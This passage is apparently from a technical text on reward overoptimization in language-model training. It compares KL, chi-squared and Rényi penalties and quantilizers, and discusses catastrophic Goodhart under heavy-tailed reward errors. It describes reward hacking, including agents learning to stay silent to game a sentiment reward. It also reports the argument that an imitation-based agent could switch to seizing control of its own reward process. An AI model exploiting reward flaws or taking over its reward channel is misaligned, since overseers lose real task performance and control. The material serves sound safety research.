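Each penalty caps how many times more likely an output can be under the optimized policy than under the base policy. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5 under the base policy, the cap is exp(0.5/β) for a KL penalty and 1 + 0.5/β for a chi-squared penalty. Replacing KL with chi-squared therefore lowers the cap from about 270,000 to 13.5 at β = 0.04, and from about 5 × 10²¹ to 51 at β = 0.01.

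In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues use this in a method called chi-squared preference optimization. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without building a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the log of the density ratio as the response's reward. The new method uses β times the sum of the ratio and its log, which amounts to penalizing half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The KL term is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can drive some responses to zero probability, which the derivation of DPO does not allow. With the mixed penalty, the optimal policy's density ratio is still at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, for rewards between 0 and R.

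They chose chi-squared because of what reward-model training achieves. It makes the mean squared error small on responses from the base. The order-2 Hölder bound then limits the policy's average error:

E_π[|X|] ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · E_γ[X²] ).

If the root mean square error under the base is 0.1 and χ² is 3, the policy's average error is at most 0.2. No similar bound holds for KL, because χ² can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is small.

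A simplified version of their example shows the difference. An ordinary response makes up half of the base's output and earns 0.5. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a base probability of one in 2,000. Everything else earns 0. If the preference data contain neither rare response, the reward model may swap their rewards. At β = 0.032, the best policy for this mistaken reward then gives the worthless response more than 99.9 per cent of the time under a KL penalty, but 0.9 per cent of the time under a chi-squared penalty.

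A larger β would protect the KL policy but also make it produce more of the responses that earn nothing. At its best weight, about 0.15, the KL policy earns 0.03 less than a policy that always gives the ordinary response, while the chi-squared policy at its own best weight earns only 0.001 less.

The general guarantee holds only if the model can represent the optimal policy and the rewards implied by every policy it can represent stay within a limited range. Developers can measure and clip that range, but they cannot easily check whether a neural network can represent the optimal policy.

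### Coverage and best-of-n

The same two kinds of bound determine how well best-of-n sampling can do with an imperfect reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare a method's response with those of a better policy that the method is trying to match. They measure how well the base covers the better policy using the density ratio of the better policy to the base. *Average coverage* is the mean of this ratio under the better policy, which equals 1 + χ², and *uniform coverage* is its maximum.

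For any method and any average coverage C of at least 16 that the base permits, there is a case where the method falls short of the better policy by at least √C/4 times the reward model's root mean square error. If C is 100 and the error is 0.02, the shortfall in that case is at least 0.05.

Best-of-n does not generally reach this limit. Drawing more responses raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. For best-of-100, 1 + χ² is at most about 50, so the average error can be about seven times the reward model's root mean square error, and this factor grows as √n. If the designers know only the average coverage and choose the best n, the shortfall shrinks as the error to the power 2/3, while the best possible rate is proportional to the error. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would give a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n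 matches the best rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when uniform coverage is also good.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, which samples from the chi-squared optimum by rejection sampling. It estimates λ from one set of draws and filters a second set. The ratio cap and the number of draws required are both roughly R/β, whereas sampling the KL optimum in the same way could take around exp(R/β) draws. The method reaches the best possible rate when β is well chosen, and more draws do not push its performance below the guaranteed level.

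A trained policy may have no ratio cap, even when it is nearly optimal under a penalty whose exact optimum has one. This approach also avoids that problem, because the developer trains no new policy. The method returns one of at most N + 1 draws, which caps the ratio at N + 1, much as in best-of-n, however badly it estimates λ.

The experiments show a smaller benefit from inference-time pessimism than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues compared it, at its best β, with best-of-8,192. They used the model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general test (MMLU). With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent relative to the base, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent, within the margin of error. Inference-time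 pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because each answer was simply right or wrong. A policy that gives only correct answers can have the same density ratio on all of them, in which case average and uniform coverage are equal. They expect a larger difference between the two for tasks such as judging whole proofs.

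### What stronger penalties cost in reward

For the same limit in nats, a stricter divergence allows a smaller rise in reward, though the difference can be small. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the base, and each divergence is limited to 1 nat. The table gives the largest possible rise in expected proxy reward under each limit, and the highest probability that an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base can reach.

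| Limit of 1 nat on | Highest rise in proxy reward | Ceiling on the event |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.41 | 0.059 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.16 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Max-divergence | 1.02 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Limiting max-divergence instead of KL reduces the gain by 28 per cent and lowers the upper bound on the event's probability by a factor of about 20 million. At 10 nats the gain is only 7 per cent smaller, 4.14 instead of 4.47. Limiting max-divergence is worthwhile when high rewards come from many moderately unusual responses.

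A stricter divergence limit is a poor choice when the only good response is very rare, because it caps the probability of success as well as disaster. If the base solves a problem once in a million tries, a policy within 1 nat of it could solve the problem about 9.5 per cent of the time under a KL limit, but less than 0.2 per cent of the time under a Rényi limit of order 2 and about three times in a million under a max-divergence limit.

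Penalties show the same pattern. Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail, β = 0.01, and the base solves a problem once in a million tries. The optimal policy under a KL penalty solves it almost every time, while the optimal policy under a penalty of (β/2) · χ² solves it about once in 10,000 tries. The guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization includes this loss in performance as a term proportional to β times the average density ratio of the comparison policy. A policy that always solves a problem the base solves half the time has an average ratio of 2, so the term is about 0.02. For a policy that always solves the one-in-a-million problem, the term is about 10,000, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Huang and colleagues therefore promise only to match policies that the base covers well.

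Lowering β recovers the reward but loses the protection. If a policy solves half the time a problem that the base policy solves one time in a million, it has made the solution 500,000 times as likely, whatever the penalty. If the rare response were an exploit with the same score, the same penalty would make it just as likely, because the optimal policy depends only on scores and base probabilities.

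## What heavy-tailed reward errors add

A limit on KL divergence gives a useful bound on expected cost only if extreme costs are rare enough under the base distribution. The same condition applies to the error X = U − V, but errors bring an added danger because training favours the actions where they inflate the proxy reward most. A hidden cost need not affect the proxy reward, so training may not favour the costly actions.

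Kwa and colleagues worked out what happens when such errors are heavy-tailed. They call X heavy-tailed if P(X > x) · e^(sx) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. This means the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions and distributions with a maximum value are light-tailed.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

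Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However large a target M and however small a limit ε we choose, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

Suppose the error is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability x⁻², so its mean is 2. A policy raises the probability of an error above t from t⁻² to t^(−1/2), without changing the relative probabilities of errors within the range above t or within the range below it. Errors above t average 2t, so they contribute t^(−1/2) · 2t = 2√t to the new mean. The two-outcome formula gives the KL divergence.

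| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | Policy's probability | Density ratio above t | Rise in mean error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 10⁶ | 200 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 10⁹ | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00001 | 10¹⁵ | 200,000 | 0.0003 |

The error grows a thousandfold down the table while the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of about 400. If the true utility V is unaffected, the proxy reward rises by as much as the error does.

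The general proof raises the probability that the error X exceeds t to c/t, for some constant c. In the limit of large t, this adds at least c to the mean, because errors above t average more than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. For an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, and the KL divergence approaches a positive value.

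Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore multiply the probability of every response with a reward above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. The KL divergence between the response distributions then equals the KL divergence between the reward distributions, and some setting of the token probabilities produces this policy.

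With a heavy-tailed reward, the usual training objective, E_π[U] − β · KL, therefore has no maximum for any β. The exponentially tilted policy does not exist, because the average of exp(U/β) under the base is infinite. A model with a limited context has finitely many responses, so its reward has a highest value and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it gets large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A power law cut off at 10¹² would still allow almost everything in the table.

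These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. As with the one-in-a-billion disaster, training would probably miss such rare responses unless it could reach them in small steps that each earn more reward. To test this, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted its penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its responses were almost entirely "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would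 have prevented it.

With a fixed β, they think it more likely that the KL divergence and the reward both grow without limit, in which case true utility may grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a target. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits are extreme enough, lowering quality reduces the proxy reward only a little, while exploiting less often reduces it a lot. Quality therefore falls when the KL divergence has a fixed limit.

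### No gain, a loss, and a hidden cost

Kwa and colleagues call their result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The outcome is milder than the name suggests if true utility is light-tailed, because their Theorem 2 (a version of the bound for light-tailed costs) implies that the policy's average true utility stays close to the base model's whenever the KL divergence is small. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while average true utility approaches a value no higher than the base model's.

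True utility can also fall if it is heavy-tailed too. Suppose each unit of error in the power-law example comes with half a unit of real harm, so that V = −X/2 and U = X/2. The policy in the first row then raises the proxy reward by 100 and lowers true utility by 100, with the same KL divergence of 0.13 nats. Theorem 1 applies to losses as well as gains, so the drop in true utility has no limit either.

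The hidden cost that a quantilizer bounds differs from both of these. A fault in the accounts might credit a trading agent with a billion in profit it never made. The error is a billion, but nobody is harmed, and an agent that learns to trigger the fault has only stopped being useful. A market crash might instead cost a billion and have an ordinary score. In that case the error and the true utility have heavy tails but the proxy reward does not, so a designer who inspects the proxy reward can rule out the runaway profit but not the crash.

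### When errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues have a much more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. Their Theorem 4 assumes that X and V are light-tailed, that V has no upper limit and that U has a continuous distribution. With these assumptions, the expected true utility of the optimal policy under a KL penalty goes to infinity as the penalty's weight β shrinks to zero.

Theorem 4 is false as stated. Let V be a standard normal variable and let X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U = X + V = −V is continuous. Maximizing U then means minimizing V, so expected true utility goes to minus infinity. The missing assumption is that X and V are independent under the base distribution. The paper's discussion lists Theorem 4 among the results that need this assumption, but the formal statement omits it and the proof does not use it. The proof's last step also assumes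 that the limit it is meant to establish is infinite.

The result has a short proof when X and V are independent. The optimal policy multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(X/β) · exp(V/β). The factor in X doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V has the distribution it would have had if the reward had contained no error. V has no upper limit here, so its mean grows without bound as β shrinks. If V is normal with standard deviation 2 and X is normal with standard deviation 1, then at β = 1 the optimal policy raises mean true utility by 4 and the mean error by 1, at a KL divergence of 2.5 nats.

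The proof also requires exp(X/β) and exp(V/β) to have finite averages for every β, and some light-tailed distributions don't meet this condition. For example, if the error's tail falls like e^(−x), no optimal policy exists when β is 1 or less.

Theorem 6 gives a similar result for a policy that samples from the base and keeps only responses with U above a threshold t. It assumes that the error X and true utility V are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that the ratio of P(X > t + 1) to P(X > t) goes to zero as t rises. Expected true utility then goes to infinity as t rises. Normal errors meet the last condition, but exponential ones do not. If the error's tail falls like e^(−x) and V is standard normal, expected true utility rises by only 1, even as t goes to infinity.

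Independence is hard to replace with a weaker condition. Expected true utility can stay bounded even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true utility V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high score then almost always belongs to a response with V between −1 and 1 and a large error, because a variance of 4 produces extreme values far more often than a variance of 1 does. The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected true utility as the score threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because responses with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Either limit is finite, whereas under independence expected true utility would grow without bound.

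### What a ratio cap changes

A ratio cap prevents unlimited proxy reward. In the power-law example, a policy with a cap of 100 raises the mean error most by sampling only from the top 1 per cent of errors, which are those above 10 and have a mean of 20. The quantilizer's guarantee alone limits the mean error only to 200, or 100 times the base's mean of 2, but the known shape of the tail lowers that limit to 20. The capped policy has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Without a cap, a policy can reach a mean error of 200 with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats.

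The cap does not make the optimization worthwhile, though. A quantilizer samples from the responses above a score threshold. Theorem 6 uses the same selection rule, and its companion, Theorem 5, covers heavy-tailed errors. Theorem 5 assumes that the error X and the true utility V are independent, that V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X, and that X is subexponential. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two independent errors is large, it is almost always because one of them is large. Under these assumptions, expected true utility returns to the base's average as the threshold rises.

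The table compares two kinds of error when true utility is standard normal. The light-tailed error is also standard normal, and the heavy-tailed one follows the power law with a mean of 2.

| Fraction kept, q | Ratio cap | Gain in true utility, normal error | Gain in true utility, power-law error | Mean power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 6 |
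| 0.01 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 200 |

With power-law errors, most of the benefit comes from mild selection. A score above 100 is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality, so scores that high give no information about quality. A quantilizer with q = 0.0001 is therefore little better than the base at its task, while every rare harm may be 10,000 times more likely.

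Kwa and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated best-of-n sampling, which has a ratio cap of n. They drew V and X independently, gave V twice the standard deviation of X in most cases, and varied n from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, true utility rose throughout. With six combinations of heavy-tailed distributions, it rose and then fell, and in five of them the fall began somewhere around n = 100 to 1,000. When the error came from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true utility never rose much above zero.

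If the tail falls fast enough, a weaker limit than a ratio cap can also bound the mean error. When P(X > x) falls like x⁻ᵃ, the average of Xᵏ is finite only if a is greater than k. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order α bounds the mean error if this average is finite for k = α/(α − 1), so a must be greater than α/(α − 1). The order must therefore be above 1.5 when a is 3, above 2 when a is 2, and above 3 when a is 1.5. A limit on KL divergence does not bound the mean error for any value of a.

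In the running example, a is 2, so order 3 is enough, and limiting the Rényi divergence of that order to 1 nat keeps the mean error below 5. The policy in the first row of the earlier table has a KL divergence of 0.13 nats but a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats at order 3. The policy in the last row has a Rényi divergence of 28.8 nats at that order, although its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study tails heavier than exponential but lighter than a power law, such as one that falls like exp(−√x). For these tails, a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the gain in proxy reward. They also tested Rényi penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. To make the rewards heavy-tailed, they raised each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its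 sign, then judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as training went on, while under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off.

Some of that stability may come from a stronger penalty, because the weight β was the same at every order and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. The stronger reward model is also only a stand-in for human judgement. Raising scores to a power does not change their ranking, so it would have had no effect on a quantilizer or best-of-n, which use only the ranking. How well those methods work depends on whether errors fill the top of the ranking.

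### Tests of reward models

Whether any of this applies in practice depends on the tails of real reward errors. Nobody can observe the errors directly, so in 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards instead. They used two reward models that newer ones have since far surpassed, one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from the chat model Llama 2.

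They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which measures how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should stabilize as the number of values included changes. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama 2's responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

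Since random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacks on language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama 2's responses. Using it 1 per cent of the time, which produces the KL divergence of 13.35 nats mentioned earlier, would add only 0.026 to the average reward. The search therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

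Later work also tends to find light tails, mostly from small samples. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores is close to that of a normal distribution, and illustrates this with 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers to one competition mathematics problem. Zhang and colleagues say that commonly used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. They also trained a model to attack a reward model directly with strings of tokens, and found heavier reward tails under a KL penalty than under Rényi penalties. Light tails on ordinary text therefore don't guarantee light tails on text that a policy has learned to produce.

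*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found that Hill estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, but it used scores scaled between 0 and 1. The paper calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Bounded scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the sense that matters for catastrophic Goodhart, so this variation is not evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows other ways that tail estimates can mislead, using toxicity scores for the output of four language models. Zhou estimated a tail index that is zero for tails that fall exponentially and positive for power laws. Adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28 in a trial with 2,000 prompts, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The indices for all four models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails.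 But the scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and the indices fell to between −0.18 and 0 after Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale.

Zhou points out that the 2024 tests of reward models neither fitted a parametric tail distribution nor checked whether such a fit was stable. The toxicity scores looked heavy-tailed when they were not, but a heavy tail can also look light if the sample is too small to include the rare extremes. A sample of 16,000 responses can at best show the tail down to probabilities of about one in several thousand. The policies in the power-law example exploit events 10,000 to 10¹⁶ times rarer than that.

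Reward tests can make runaway proxy rewards less of a worry, but even a perfect measurement of the rewards would be weak evidence about harms that the reward leaves out. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error. They note that the error and the true utility could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out in the reward, but they consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice. However, this cancellation is what happens in a rare disaster with an ordinary score, the case quantilizers were designed for.

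### Overoptimization with light tails

If reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, stronger optimization should keep helping, but it often does not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the best-known experiments, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized against an imperfect reward model and evaluated the results with a stronger "gold-standard" one. In its summary, the learned reward may keep rising while performance under the gold standard levels off and eventually declines, a pattern called *overoptimization*.

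Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true utility. A policy may reach large errors by producing features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. The other explanations they mention are that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

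Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how dependence produces overoptimization without any heavy tail. They consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong, and suppose that the reward scores of each kind are normally distributed. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When n is small, the kind with the higher mean tends to win. When n is large, the kind with the larger standard deviation wins, because its maximum grows faster. If right answers have the higher mean μ_c but wrong answers, with mean μ_w, have the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The two maxima are roughly equal at

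n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations for right and wrong answers.

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about n = 260. As in the counterexample with variance 4, the errors are largest where true utility is not especially high. Yano and colleagues report that experiments with real reward-model scores are consistent with their theory.

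*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-n selection strengthens. A developer who can measure true reward could then stop at the peak. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. Neither approach would detect a disaster too rare to affect the average.

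When the tails are light, a policy therefore cannot get unlimited proxy reward as its KL divergence approaches zero, but it can still overoptimize the proxy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

The simplest protection against catastrophic Goodhart is to limit the reward. If the error in the power-law example cannot exceed 100, no policy with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats can raise the mean error by more than about 3, and the possible increase goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Without the limit, the policy in the first row raised the mean error by 200.

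A developer has to cap the reward of each response, because capping the average does not work. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and subtracts a KL penalty. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can bring that function close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence. Every near-optimal policy then stays very close to the base policy and gains almost no true utility.

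The effect of clipping also depends on where the limit is set. Suppose V is standard normal and the error follows the power law. If the developer clips scores at 100, strict selection still returns almost only responses with large errors, now tied at the top score. If the developer clips scores at 3, about 17 per cent of the base's responses tie at the top, and choosing among them at random raises true utility by about 0.8. Stricter selection doesn't reduce this gain, because no response can score above 3. To set the limit well, the developer needs to know roughly where scores stop reflecting quality, which requires some information about the errors.

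Clipping has a drawback when the true utility is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a rare gain or loss can matter more than years of ordinary trading. If the developer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one, so clipping introduces a new error where accuracy matters most for safety. Clipping does less harm when the reward was never the intended goal. For example, developers of Atari agents routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

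A bounded reward can still lead to overoptimization. Hsu and colleagues used learned reward models to choose among answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, then checked the chosen answers with a rule-based test. The reward models' scores were scaled to between 0 and 1. As the number of answers in best-of-n sampling increased from 1 to 1,024, accuracy generally improved at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

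Using the rule itself as the reward removes the learned model's errors but leaves any flaws in the rule. With a pass-or-fail reward and a very small β, the optimal policy gives only responses that pass, in the same relative proportions as the base. If the base solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and exploits a flaw in the rule 0.1 per cent of the time, exploits make up about 1 per cent of the optimal policy's responses. If the base instead solves the problem once in a million tries and exploits the flaw once in a thousand, exploits make up 99.9 per cent.

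Limiting the reward also does not limit the harm. In the earlier disaster example, a difference of 0.55 in proxy reward made the disaster a million times likelier, and a reward that runs from 0 to 1 allows a difference that large.

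## When the base distribution is a learned imitation

A ratio cap limits a policy's expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's, which doesn't help if the base's expected cost is large. Taylor suggested starting from the actions a person would take. Nobody can write that distribution down, so developers train a model to imitate people and use the model as the base. The people's actual behaviour is then a third distribution, the *demonstrator* τ, alongside the policy π and the base γ. We have reason to trust the demonstrator, but the quantilizer's guarantee only bounds the policy's expected cost relative to the imitator's.

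Cohen and colleagues show that the policy π and the demonstrator τ can both be as close as we like to the imitator γ in KL divergence while KL(π‖τ) is infinite. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it once in 200 decisions. Then KL(τ‖γ) is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes takes the action the demonstrator never takes. This policy has not optimized anything, so the infinite divergence comes entirely from the imitator's error.

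Ordinary training is bad at removing such faults. An imitator learns by predicting what people did, which reduces KL(τ‖γ), an average over the demonstrator's actions. If the imitator causes a disaster once in a million decisions and people never do, this adds only a millionth of a nat to the divergence. But if the disaster does a billion units of harm, the imitator's expected harm per decision is 1,000, while the demonstrator's is zero.

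Unlike KL limits, caps on probability ratios can be combined. If π/γ never exceeds M and γ/τ never exceeds K, then π/τ never exceeds MK. A quantilizer based on the imitator would therefore have a safety guarantee relative to the demonstrator if γ/τ were capped, but training the imitator by prediction doesn't ensure such a cap.

### How an optimizer can use the imitator's uncertainty

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which starts with many models of the demonstrator, weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions, and averages their predictions. They study a version called Solomonoff induction, in which the models include every computable one and each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's initial weight.

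1. Take any model of the demonstrator and any event E that has never happened, such as the agent being about to email the White House.
2. Write a second model that behaves like the first until E happens and from then on pursues the proxy reward almost optimally. Its program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers the code for recognizing E, computing the reward and searching for a good policy.
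3. The second model's initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.
4. Since E has never happened, both models have made the same predictions so far, and the data cannot have changed their relative weight.
5. The same holds for every model in the mixture. When E first happens, models that switch to optimizing therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

The imitator thus gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it. The optimizer's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ · log 2 nats, or 13.9 nats if Δ is 20 bits. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the limit about twice as large as the proof requires.)

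The optimizer adds these 13.9 nats to the KL divergence only once, however long it goes on acting. Over a million tokens, they average 0.000014 nats per token. Because the total is the sum of the divergences at each step, a policy can also imitate the base distribution until E happens and save its allowed KL divergence for that moment.

The limit does not depend on how safe the demonstrator is or on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The passage of time alone produces simple new events, because some large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, an agent's trillionth step is unprecedented when it arrives, and "step 10¹²" takes few bits to specify. Cohen and colleagues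 compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How alarming this is depends on whether near-maximal proxy reward requires harm and on how large Δ is, neither of which the theorem establishes. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent might secure maximal reward permanently by taking control of the process that assigns it, but they treat this as a plausible assumption. They give no figure for Δ, which includes a constant for what they describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. These would probably take at least hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language. A KL limit for the agent's whole lifetime may exceed that. For example, a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, which is enough for a switch that takes 1,400 bits to describe.

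### Whether a ratio cap would help

The proof bounds the density ratio itself. The optimizing policy makes no course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so any ratio cap looser than 2^Δ permits that policy. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that if a quantilizer ranks whole courses of action and q is at most 2^(−Δ), its expected proxy reward is at least as high as the optimizing policy's. If only unsafe behaviour earns that much, the quantilizer behaves unsafely.

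The quantilizer's bound still holds, but the expected harm under the base distribution is no longer small. Suppose Δ is 20 bits and the optimizer would certainly cause a disaster that does a billion units of harm. The imitator's expected harm is then at least 950 units, even if the demonstrator would never cause the disaster.

A tighter cap does limit the damage. The table compares a KL limit of 10 nats with a ratio cap of about 22,000, which is the cap of a quantilizer with the same KL divergence. It assumes that the optimizer's share of the imitator equals the minimum in the proof.

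| Extra program length, Δ | Optimizer's share of the imitator | Highest probability of optimizing, KL limit | Highest probability of optimizing, ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 bits | 10⁻⁶ | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.15 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1,000 bits | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 0.015 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹⁷ |

If the switch to optimizing has a very short description, the problem is in the base distribution, and replacing the KL limit with a cap of the same strength does not fix it. If the description is long, the cap prevents this failure almost completely, while the KL limit still allows it more than once in 100 tries. Nobody knows which row is closest to a real language model, or whether program length is a good predictor of which behaviors such a model still gives meaningful probability.

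### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using Mixtral-8x7B, a now-outdated open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, without fine-tuning, played the student. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

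Mixtral also served as the base distribution. The experimenters had found a fixed penalty per token hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it or learned nothing, so they designed the policy network to keep each episode's total KL divergence within a budget. The budget was 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned far less reward than the others.

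The teachers learned to say very little, because Mixtral tended to answer a silent teacher with an empty student reply, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the teacher fell silent less reliably. The agents used much of their budgets in the first few turns. Staying silent afterwards added little KL divergence, because by then Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

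GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the less optimized teacher in every pairing, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Pairing | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

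The experimenters then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Someone looking only at the average KL per token would have expected the agents to behave more like Mixtral.

Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat policy is further from the people than from the model that imitates them. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no measurement of the human conversations to check it against.

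A cap of the same size on the probability ratio would not have prevented the silence. If a policy always falls silent and its total KL divergence from Mixtral is 20 nats, Mixtral itself must fall silent in at least one in 485 million episodes on average. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/485 million of Mixtral's episodes could then always fall silent too.

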